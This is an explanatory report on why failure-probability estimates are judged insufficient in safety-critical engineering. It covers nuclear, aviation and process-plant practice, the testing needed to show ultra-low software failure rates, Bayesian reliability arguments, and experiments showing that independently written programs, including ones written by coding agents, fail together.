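# Why probabilistic safety methods are judged insufficient in safety-critical engineering, and what follows for learned AI systems

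## What do engineers mean by probabilistic, deterministic and proved safety?

Safety-critical engineering is the design of equipment whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include drug-infusion pumps, shutdown systems in chemical plants, railway signalling, aircraft controls and nuclear reactors. The computer systems that move money between banks pose a related problem, because their failure can bring an economy to a halt. Before any of these systems goes into service, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough, usually based partly on an estimate of how often something will fail. Engineers accept such estimates for some hazards but refuse to rely on them for others.

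That refusal matters more now that companies want to put machine learning into the same equipment, because most of what a developer can say about a learned system is statistical. The older industries' standards call for failure probabilities for parts that wear out, and for disciplined development and fixed design rules to guard against design mistakes. Mathematical proof of safety is used only occasionally, although people commonly believe that these industries demand it while AI developers offer only percentages.

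### Risk, and two ways to fail

Engineers use a weaker definition of safety than the everyday one, in which a safe thing cannot hurt anybody. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety systems built from electrical, electronic or programmable parts, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a technical report on using AI in such systems, uses the same definitions. Probability is therefore part of what safety means, even in the fields with the strictest reputations. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that how much risk is tolerable is a social and political question, and that people seem to accept deaths on the road that they would not accept in aviation or rail.

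The severity of a failure is often easier to judge than its likelihood. Everyone can picture a pressure vessel bursting, for example. How hard it is to estimate the likelihood depends on what causes the failure.

A random hardware failure comes from ageing or physical stress, as when a spring loses its tension or a contact corrodes. Engineers can't predict when a particular spring will fail, but they can measure the fairly steady rate at which a large batch fails. A systematic failure comes from a mistake and recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation will remove it. Replacing a worn valve fixes the problem, but a new copy of a faulty program has the same fault. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* lists the typical sources of systematic failure as errors in writing the safety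 requirements, in designing, making or installing the hardware, and in writing the software.

Software does not wear out. If a program handles an input correctly today, it will do so in ten years, given working hardware and the same starting internal state. Programs still fail at unforeseen moments because their inputs vary. Suppose a controller divides by the difference between two temperature readings and crashes when they are equal. In one plant, that might happen once in 10,000 readings. The crashes would look random from the control room, and an engineer could work out their rate. In a second plant with coarser sensors, the readings might be equal once in 100 times, so the same program would crash a hundred times as often. The crash rate therefore depends on both the program and its operational profile, which is the mix of inputs and conditions a system meets in use and how often each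 occurs.

This is why the spread of computers changed safety engineering. According to ISO/IEC, when safety functions were purely hardware, functional safety concentrated on making random hardware failures rarer and less harmful; as software took over those functions, attention moved to systematic failures introduced during design and development.

A physical fault and a design mistake can also act together. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, which measures the angle of the oncoming air. Bloomfield and Rushby blame the engineering process for not dealing with the likelihood and hazards of a single fault in that sensor. Sensors break, and their makers can estimate how often. The decision to let one broken sensor cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly was a systematic fault, present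 in every aircraft with that design.

### An estimate, a rule and a proof

Engineers can support a claim that a system is safe from these failures in three different ways, which outsiders tend to confuse. Probabilistic assurance is an estimate of the chance or rate of failure. A deterministic requirement is a rule that the design must satisfy however likely or unlikely the failure is. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets a written specification for every input the model covers.

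Nuclear power uses both probabilistic estimates and deterministic rules. The rules require a plant to withstand a set of design-basis accidents, which are severe but credible events such as a sudden breach of the reactor's cooling system. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the analysis for such a breach. The engineer assumes that the breach has happened, along with the worst single failure of a safety system, and calculates whether the emergency cooling still prevents damage to the core. The result is a pass or a fail against fixed limits, such as a maximum fuel temperature or radiation dose. The calculation does not use the probability of the breach. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2024) likewise defines deterministic regulation as assessing safety without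 regard to how probable or frequent an event is.

In a probabilistic analysis of the same plant, analysts list thousands of possible accident sequences, assign a frequency to each initiating event and a probability to each later failure, and add up the results. At the first level, the sum is the core-damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. At further levels, analysts estimate the chance of a radioactive release and the harm to people outside the plant. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1997) proposed objectives of one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years and one large early release in 100,000 for judging changes to existing American plants. A country with a hundred reactors, each exactly at the first objective, should expect an average of one core-damage accident per century.

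Deterministic and probabilistic methods each cover for a weakness in the other. Designing against a fixed list of accidents protects only against those on the list. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island grew out of interacting equipment failures and human errors. According to Touzet and colleagues, deterministic analysis had struggled to predict this kind of sequence, while the newer probabilistic methods could model it well. A probabilistic estimate, however, is only as good as the frequencies that go into it and the sequences the analysts thought of. Deterministic rules are there partly because the estimate might be wrong. The NRC treats defence in depth, the use of several successive safeguards, as a way of applying deterministic principles to account for uncertainties.

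Deterministic safety analysis also draws on probabilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports that some countries sort their design-basis accidents by expected frequency, with "infrequent faults" between one in 100 and one in 10,000 per year and "limiting faults" between one in 10,000 and one in a million. This sorting requires a rough probability judgement before the deterministic analysis begins, although designers must still consider certain rarer accidents because they represent a type of risk the plant has to survive. The analysis itself can also use statistics. Analysts once gave every parameter a pessimistic value, but the IAEA no longer suggests fully pessimistic analysis in most cases, partly because it can mask important phenomena. One accepted alternative uses realistic computer models, then quantifies and combines the uncertainties.

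American reactor rules have recently come to rely more on probabilistic estimates, but they still include a fixed test. Part 53, a new licensing route for reactors, took effect in April 2026. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) says that it makes probabilistic risk assessment central, whereas the assessment was largely complementary under the older routes. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that a fixed dose limit of 25 rem still applies to design-basis accidents, while risk measures apply to other events. The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also requires at least two independent layers of defence, so that "no single layer of defense, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon."

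A simpler example comes from aviation, where an airliner must still be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the most critical point of the take-off, roughly when the aircraft is going too fast to stop on the remaining runway. Engines rarely fail, and failures at that moment are rarer still, but Touzet and colleagues write that the design must guarantee survival regardless of the failure's low probability.

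The term "deterministic" is misleading because it suggests certainty. A manufacturer who meets the take-off rule has shown only that the aircraft survives one named event. The rule does not cover the loss of every engine to a flock of birds, and people who work with it do not consider it proof that the aircraft cannot crash.

Formal verification comes closest to what laypeople mean by proof. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do, and then prove that a mathematical model of the design meets it. The result does not include a failure frequency. But the proof covers only the model and the specification, and it cannot show that the specification is right. Proving the MCAS software correct against its written requirements would not have fixed the problem, which was in the requirements themselves. Where a proof is not feasible, Bloomfield and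 Rushby write, developers combine weaker methods such as testing, manual review and static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it). Civil aviation has built its safety record mainly on these methods, with very little formal verification.

### The numerical targets

When engineers use numbers, the most widely used scale is the one in IEC 61508. The current edition is the second, from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third. The standard sorts safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest.

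The measure depends on how often the function is needed. If it is needed no more than once a year, engineers use the average probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that the function fails when it is needed. If it is needed more often or all the time, like the electronic flight controls of an aircraft, they use the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Rausand gives the bands as follows.

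| Level | On demand: average pfd | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The two columns are roughly comparable despite their different magnitudes, because a year has 8,760 hours, close to 10⁴. A function that fails dangerously 10⁻⁸ times an hour therefore fails about 10⁻⁴ times a year.

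Aviation is at the far end of this scale, with a target probability for catastrophic failure below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or about one in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe the target as a failure not expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years accumulate 90 million hours, so at 10⁻⁹ per hour the expected number of such failures across the fleet is 0.09, consistent with that description. For a single aircraft, a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, far longer than any test could run. Aviation combines this target with another fixed rule, that no single fault may lead to a catastrophic failure.

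Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in that assessment, a distinction that is easily lost in a figure like this. Suppose an engineer claims a rate of 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence, and so should expect to be wrong one time in twenty. If the true rate in those cases is 10⁻⁵, they alone add 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the expected rate, which is five hundred times the target. For claims this extreme, the quality of the supporting argument can therefore matter more than the claimed rate.

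### A case where the probability does its job

For example, a shut-off valve on a pressure vessel stays open during normal operation, and its one safety task is to close when the pressure gets too high. Its dangerous failure is to stick open, and the rate of that failure, λ, is estimated from past records at one in a million hours. A stuck valve looks the same as a working one until it needs to close, so technicians run a proof test, a check for hidden faults, once a year and repair the valve if they find it stuck.

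Just after a test, the chance that the valve is stuck is close to zero. After t hours it is about λt, and just before the next test it has reached 8,760 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.00876. The climb is very nearly a straight line, so the average over the year is half the final value. With T for the interval between tests:

average pfd ≈ λT / 2 = (10⁻⁶ × 8,760) / 2 ≈ 0.0044

That lies in the SIL 2 band. Testing every three months would bring it down to 0.0011.

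The valve's pfd of 0.0044 is useful because an engineer can compare the resulting risk with a tolerable one. Suppose the pressure would pass the danger point once in ten years, and the vessel bursts if the valve does not close. The valve would then fail to prevent a burst 0.1 × 0.0044 times a year, or once in about 2,300 years. If the owner and the regulator have agreed to tolerate one burst in 2,000 years, the whole safety function may have a pfd of up to 0.005. The valve accounts for 0.0044 of that, which leaves only 0.0006 for the pressure sensor and the electronics that signal the valve to close. The designer therefore knows to buy a very good sensor or have the valve tested more often.

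Even in this favourable case, a rule can override the calculated probability. Under one of the standard's two routes, the level a designer may claim also depends on redundancy and on the safe failure fraction, which is the share of a device's random failures that are harmless or detected by its automatic diagnostics. According to Rausand, a designer can claim only SIL 1 for a simple device with no backup and a fraction below 60%, whatever its calculated pfd, and cannot use a complex device in the same position at all.

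The rate of one failure in a million hours can be estimated from service records. A single valve would have to run for 114 years, on average, to show one failure, but a manufacturer with a thousand of them in service for five years has nearly 44 million valve-hours on record. At this rate, it should have seen about 44 valves stick, and a count of that size gives the rate to within about 15% either way. The estimate assumes that there are many identical valves, that the conditions of use stay much the same, that failures were recorded, and that the proof test finds every stuck valve. It covers only sticking through wear or damage. If the designer chose a seal that swells in the fluid this plant uses, every valve on the site may jam together, and the figure of 0.0044 does not allow for that.

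Software has trouble meeting each of these conditions. All copies of a program share the same design mistakes, so for those mistakes a thousand copies count as a sample of one. A program's failure rate changes with its operational profile, which can change without anyone noticing. A new system that must fail less than once in a billion hours should have no recorded failures from which to estimate a rate. A learned component, whose behaviour comes from training data and not from rules that engineers wrote, has these difficulties and often lacks a full specification as well. The rest of this report examines what engineers and regulators require instead when the conditions that make a probability trustworthy are missing, and how far those requirements can be applied to systems that learn.

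## How much testing would show that software almost never fails?

The most direct way to learn how often a program fails is to run it on realistic inputs and count the failures. With very reliable software the count will usually be zero, so testers need to know how much they can infer from a run without failures.

Suppose that a program has the same unknown probability p of failing on every input, and that the outcome on one input has no bearing on the next. The program then handles one input correctly with probability 1 − p, and n inputs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n successes can ask how large p could be before such a run would be a surprise. If a surprise means a chance of 5%, the limit is where

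(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

If a program fails on a random input with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n for small p, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure probability. A stricter tester who sets it to 1% gets a 99% bound of about 4.6/n. After 3,000 inputs without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the program fails less than once in 1,000 inputs. The 95% means that a worse program would pass this test at most one time in twenty. The chance that this particular program is good enough need not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the program was to be good before the test.

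*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies both bounds to the SIL bands. The table gives its figures for the least demanding edge of each band. The last column converts the 95% figure for hours into years of running on one machine.

| Level | Failure-free demands, 95% / 99% confidence | Failure-free hours, 95% / 99% confidence | Years on one machine, 95% |
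|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 / 46 | 300,000 / 460,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 300 / 460 | 3 million / 4.6 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 / 4,600 | 30 million / 46 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 / 46,000 | 300 million / 460 million | 34,000 |

Each step up the scale makes the test ten times longer. The on-demand figures look manageable. If a simulator can present one demand a minute to a shutdown system, 46,000 demands take 32 days. For continuous operation, even SIL 1 is impractical to demonstrate on a single machine, because testing an hour of operation normally takes an hour.

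### A million years on one machine

The figures are larger still for aircraft controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy should expect to wait 1,141,550 years for a failure. With ten copies the expected wait is about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is 114 years. A single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, and showing with 95% confidence that the system meets its target would take a failure-free test three times as long. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant computers are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

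In practice, developers find a bug, fix it and test again, and the time between failures tends to lengthen. A reliability growth model is a formula fitted to these times. Developers use it to estimate how reliable the latest version is without testing that version from scratch.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs in an earlier experiment. In program A1, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first fix, 0.0026 after the third and 0.00077 after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale, these points lie close to a straight line on which each fix cuts the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value. A system that reads ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in a 10-hour mission, so a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per mission allows only about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the line continued that far, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs. The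 last bug would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so at ten inputs a second it would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains why debugging slows down like this. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. The remaining bugs take longer to find, and removing each one improves the program less. After 40 failures in one command-and-control system, the total test time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. In data that Edward Adams collected on IBM software in the 1970s, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use.

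Littlewood's more serious objection to growth models, which applies even to modest targets, is that the last fix may have introduced a new fault, and the earlier record doesn't limit how bad that fault could be. He suggests treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free running since the last fix, so the 3/n bound applies again.

### When a clean record misleads

According to Ladkin and Littlewood, many developers want to put their total operating hours into the formula and read off a SIL. They describe a client with logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, more than three times what SIL 3 requires at 95% confidence. Such claims usually fail because the formula is valid only under conditions that the logs do not establish. Future inputs must follow the same operational profile as past ones, trials must be independent, the probability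 of failure must stay constant, and somebody must have noticed every failure.

The profile has to be identical, not just similar. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, in which the program stops doing its normal job so that a technician can inspect its internal data. The technician enters this mode with a particular combination of inputs. The supplier's operating records leave out maintenance sessions, and the customer may not know that the mode exists. If the customer's plant occasionally produces that combination of inputs, the program will enter maintenance mode and fail, even though its past and future profiles match in every other respect.

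The difference may also lie in something that nobody thought to record. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who had explicitly tried to keep their software from depending on GPS signals, and who assured assessors that it did not. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working. Years of records from places with good reception would not have revealed the problem.

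Successive inputs are not independent trials if the program carries information over from one to the next. An operating system does this constantly, so the only sensible trial is a whole session from start-up to shut-down, with every input in order. Hardly any such sequence occurs twice, and 100 million hours of logs contain far fewer than 100 million trials. Even separate sessions may not be independent. For example, Linux deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up so that its random-number generator can use the leftover contents. By contrast, a reactor protection system can meet the independence condition if it returns to the same initial state after each demand.

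Failures also come in clusters. An aircraft may fly for some time through the kind of weather its software handles badly, or a first failure may corrupt the program's memory and cause a second. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model this with an extra parameter, the chance that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, every test in a series has the same outcome as the first, so the later tests add no evidence. A program with a failure probability just above one in 10,000 would then pass a series of any length with a probability of almost 0.9999.

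A long test needs an automatic checker, which engineers call a test oracle, to detect failures. If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, a test with no detected failures supports a bound of only 6/n. If the people who wrote the oracle misunderstood a requirement in the same way as the programmers, it will miss every failure caused by that misunderstanding, and a longer test will not help.

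### Where testing is enough

Testing can still show that software meets a modest target. Showing with 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is at most 10⁻³ takes about 4,600 representative demands without a failure. But Littlewood observes that many projects budget for little or no operational testing of the completed design.

The primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has about 100,000 lines of code. Its original target was a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴. According to Littlewood, the tests behind the safety case were intensive but not statistically representative of real demands, so nobody could calculate a pfd from them. Experts considered the tests together with an analysis of the code and the quality of the development process, and agreed that the evidence supported 10⁻³. A re-examination of the wider plant's safety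 case found that a pfd of 10⁻³ was enough. Engineers carried out extensive statistical testing only after the system was licensed.

Testing can also be made faster. The defence reliability handbook *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* suggests running many copies in parallel on different data, or running the same code on a faster computer than the one it will use in service. Butler and Finelli calculated how testing time depends on how often a system receives inputs. They kept the target of one failure in a billion 10-hour missions and assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. One that receives an input every hour needs 32 years, and one that receives an input every month needs 16 days.

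They considered these figures optimistic, since a system with more time between inputs usually does more computing on each one, and the tester also has to check the answer. The tester can't choose a slower system either, because digital flight controls read about ten inputs a second or more.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should quantify software reliability wherever they can, because otherwise an arbitrary number ends up in the calculation for the whole system. In his example, a program and mechanical part A back each other up, while mechanical part B can cause a failure on its own. Part A has a failure rate of 10⁻² and part B has a rate of 10⁻⁵. Analysts often give the program an absurdly low figure such as 10⁻³¹, which makes part B look like the only one worth improving. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for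 the program, and the program and part A fail independently, the pair's failure rate is 10⁻⁴. That is ten times part B's rate, so the engineers should improve the pair first. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would be enough for them to see this.

Ashmore, who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, also found that testers can sometimes avoid statistics by testing every possible input. A small control algorithm might take three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, giving 2²⁷, or about 134 million, possible inputs. His test set-up ran 320 cases a second on each processor core, including checking each answer against a formal specification, and he estimated that a 32-core machine could try every input within a day. The operational profile then no longer matters, because every input has been tested. But adding one 32-bit input would multiply the number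 of cases by more than four billion, and the same machine would need about 1.8 million years.

Without the check, each core could run about a million cases a second, so 32 cores would take about 130 days to run the 3.6 × 10¹⁴ inputs in Butler and Finelli's 10 billion hours. With the check, they would take about 1,100 years. For a small program whose output depends only on its current input, faster computers have therefore weakened the 1993 argument, and the harder problems are now checking the answers and choosing the inputs. If the test inputs leave out a situation that arises once in a million hours, the tests cannot support a claim about failures that occur once in 10 billion hours.

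Most flight software is not of this type, because its output depends on a long history of inputs. Ashmore himself thought that the 4.6 million hours of testing needed to show a rate of one failure in a million hours was barely plausible for real-time software. He expected standards not to require such numbers, since developers could not always supply them.

### Adding other evidence

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it, such as how its developers worked and what their earlier products were like. With Bayesian statistics, an assessor can use this knowledge to choose a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. The assessor then revises the prior using the test results.

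Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini applied the method to very reliable software in 1993, the same year as Butler and Finelli's paper. Take an assessor who starts with no opinion, and gives equal weight to every possible failure rate λ. After t₀ hours without failure, the weight on each λ is proportional to e^(−λt₀), the chance that a program with that rate would have lasted so long. Averaging over these weights, the chance of a further t hours without failure is

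t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. Littlewood summarises this as a 50:50 chance that a program that has run for a given time without failing will last as long again. Software for an aircraft type that will accumulate 90 million flight hours would need 90 million failure-free hours of testing for an even chance of no failures during the type's service life, and 8.9 billion hours for a 99% chance.

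An assessor who knows more beforehand gets a better answer, but the improvement comes from the prior. If the earlier evidence is worth s hours of failure-free running, s + t₀ replaces t₀ in the formula. A year of testing adds only 8,760 hours to a prior worth a billion. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, concludes that anyone who wants to finish a test confident of less than one failure in a million hours must already be that confident at the start. He sees no way to justify that initial confidence, and advises engineers to stop claiming ultra-low failure rates.

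Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, offer a way around the problem. Careful development aims to produce a program with no dangerous faults, and sometimes succeeds. If an assessor can justify a 90% probability that a program has none, the program has at least a 90% chance of never failing dangerously, over any period and under any operational profile that stays within the same range of inputs.

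Testing adds to this. Suppose the probability that a program has no faults is only one half, and it runs for a year without failing. If it does have faults, the assessor does not know how often they cause failures. Very frequent failures would probably have shown up during the year, and very rare ones are unlikely in the next, so the worst case lies between. It turns out to be a program with about a 41% chance of surviving each year. The chance of a second clean year is then

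(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.41²) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.41) ≈ 0.83

An assessor with no opinion would have said 0.5. Starting from a 90% probability of no faults, the figure is 0.97.

This calculation is an example of conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few probabilities that the evidence can justify, then works out the most pessimistic answer consistent with them. Evidence for those probabilities is hard to find. The lowest specific defect rate Ladkin cites, from a smart-card project by the company Praxis, is 0.04 defects per thousand lines of code. At that rate, a program of 100,000 lines would contain four defects on average. If defects occur at random, it would have about a 2% chance of containing none, compared with 96% for a program of 1,000 lines. Not every defect is dangerous, so these figures somewhat understate the chance that a program has no dangerous defects, but the argument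 from fault-freeness clearly suits small, simple programs. Littlewood thought that nobody would believe a claim of perfection for a complex system such as Sizewell B's primary protection software.

Without a strong claim of this kind, caution makes the test longer. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare two assessors who want a 99% chance that a program will handle its next 46 demands. The first treats every failure probability as equally likely and needs 4,602 demands without failure. The second uses the first's probabilities only for three broad ranges, assumes the worst within each, and needs 46,861. If one failure occurs, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. With weaker starting beliefs, a single failure would leave the second assessor unsatisfied however long the program then ran without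 failing. Salako and Muhammad accept that demonstrating ultra-high reliability often remains infeasible, and that their method can help only where strong prior beliefs are justified. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which covers assisted and automated driving, similarly concludes that switching to Bayesian statistics does not in itself justify less testing on real roads.

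Conservative methods can also allow for doubts about the test itself. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the assessors think there is a 5% chance that test outcomes cluster. As failure-free tests accumulate, their worst-case confidence in a pfd below 10⁻⁴ first rises, then falls towards zero. An extremely long run without failures may suggest that the tests are too easy, or that the oracle misses failures, rather than that the program is good.

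*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that this decline does not occur if the program might have no faults. If an assessor believes a reactor protection system is 70% likely to be free of faults, confidence keeps rising but levels off below certainty. With the same 5% doubt about clustering, the paper's formula puts the ceiling at about 93%. To go higher, the assessor needs other evidence that the tests could have exposed a fault if there was one.

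## Can redundancy or fault trees supply the missing confidence?

Nobody can run one program for a billion hours, but engineers can often show that a single component fails less than once in 100 demands. If a system fails only when several such components fail together, its failure probability might be the product of theirs, which would be far smaller than any one of them.

Suppose a plant has two channels, each with its own sensor and valve, and either one can shut the plant down. Each fails once in 100 demands, a pfd of 0.01. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail on the same demand is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Multiplying the two figures this way would save much testing, because showing a pfd of 0.0001 directly takes a hundred times as many failure-free demands as showing 0.01.

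Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. A technician may have set both sensors wrongly, for example, or a flood may reach both cabinets. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it changes the sum:

shared failures: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

separate failures: 0.0095 × 0.0095 ≈ 0.00009

total ≈ 0.0006

The pair is about six times as likely to fail as the independent calculation suggests, and shared failures account for about 85% of the total. A third channel would make the contribution from separate failures negligible, but if the same causes disable it too, shared failures still leave a pfd of 0.0005. However many such channels the designer adds, the system cannot be more than 20 times less likely to fail than one channel alone.

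### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers can make shared failures rare in redundant hardware. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that physical faults are independent if the components have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding. These measures don't help with software, because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes.

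N-version programming is an attempt to avoid this problem. Several teams separately write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and a voter takes the majority answer. With three versions, the vote fails when at least two are wrong together. If each is wrong once in a million runs, independently of the others, that happens about three times in 10¹² runs. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system running once a second would then fail with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ in an hour. Without the assumption of independence, that probability could be anything from zero to about one in 100, even if each version is wrong just as rarely.

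*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large experiment to test that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a carefully checked reference program.

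Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) estimates that this would have happened on about 127 inputs if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

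The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when the computer rounds. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults occurred at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so programmers working independently make mistakes in the same places.

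Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes the method as a disciplined process with rules that keep the teams apart and control their communication. The critics said that, by this standard, the experiment was a classroom exercise, with too few acceptance tests and a six-page specification that left little room for diversity. They cited a UCLA experiment with six versions, in which developers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

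*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that counting identical faults is irrelevant, because quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independence. UCLA's 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, which left its programmers less freedom to write different programs. A group led by NASA's David Eckhardt then examined 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to UCLA's. Knight and Leveson say that the group's report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, reached the same conclusion as they did, and that one of their critics belonged to the group.

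The reply is convincing on the statistics. It leaves open whether professional programmers or a stricter process would produce programs with fewer shared failures, because nobody had run a controlled comparison. Knight and Leveson had never claimed that N-version programming was useless, and their data show a benefit. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a vote among three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one.

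*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Forty-eight of their programs passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many contained the same geometrical mistake: they calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which can be smaller than the circle through them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written with several companies' tools.

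Ron and colleagues then tried every group of three programs. Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The groups that failed did so on an average of 416 inputs, and none on more than 419. Voting removed almost all the individual mistakes, including those of one program that failed 10,469 times, but the shared mistake remained wherever two of the three programs made it.

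Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which gave 12 language models 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised the average share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. Mixing different models helped more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

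### Why nobody can test for independence

Butler and Finelli explain why testing cannot show that a particular set of versions is independent when the system must be very reliable. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. Suppose two actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A tester who runs them for 100 years, or 876,000 hours, will most likely see no joint failure and may conclude that the versions are independent, which would make the estimated failure rate of the system more than 300 times too low.

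Showing that redundant programs fail independently requires measuring how often they fail together, which takes about as long as testing the whole system. Experiments can refute independence when programs fail often enough for joint failures to appear, as they did in a 1986 experiment, but they cannot establish it at a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

### How the trees work

Analysts of a whole plant have to combine hundreds of failure probabilities, mainly using fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. The pressure vessel discussed earlier has a shut-off valve with a pfd of 0.0044, and its owner can tolerate a pfd of 0.005 for the whole shut-off function. In its fault tree, the top event is "the shut-off fails". Below it the analyst draws an OR gate, which means the shut-off fails if the valve sticks, the electronics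 fail, or the plant loses its pressure reading. The vessel has two pressure sensors, and both must fail for the reading to be lost, so that cause needs an AND gate.

For an OR gate the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small. For an AND gate the analyst multiplies them, if the causes are independent. With a pfd of 0.01 for each sensor and 0.0002 for the electronics, the tree gives these results:

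| Cause | Sensors independent | 5% of sensor failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Valve sticks | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| Electronics fail | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Both sensors fail | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |
| Shut-off fails | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |

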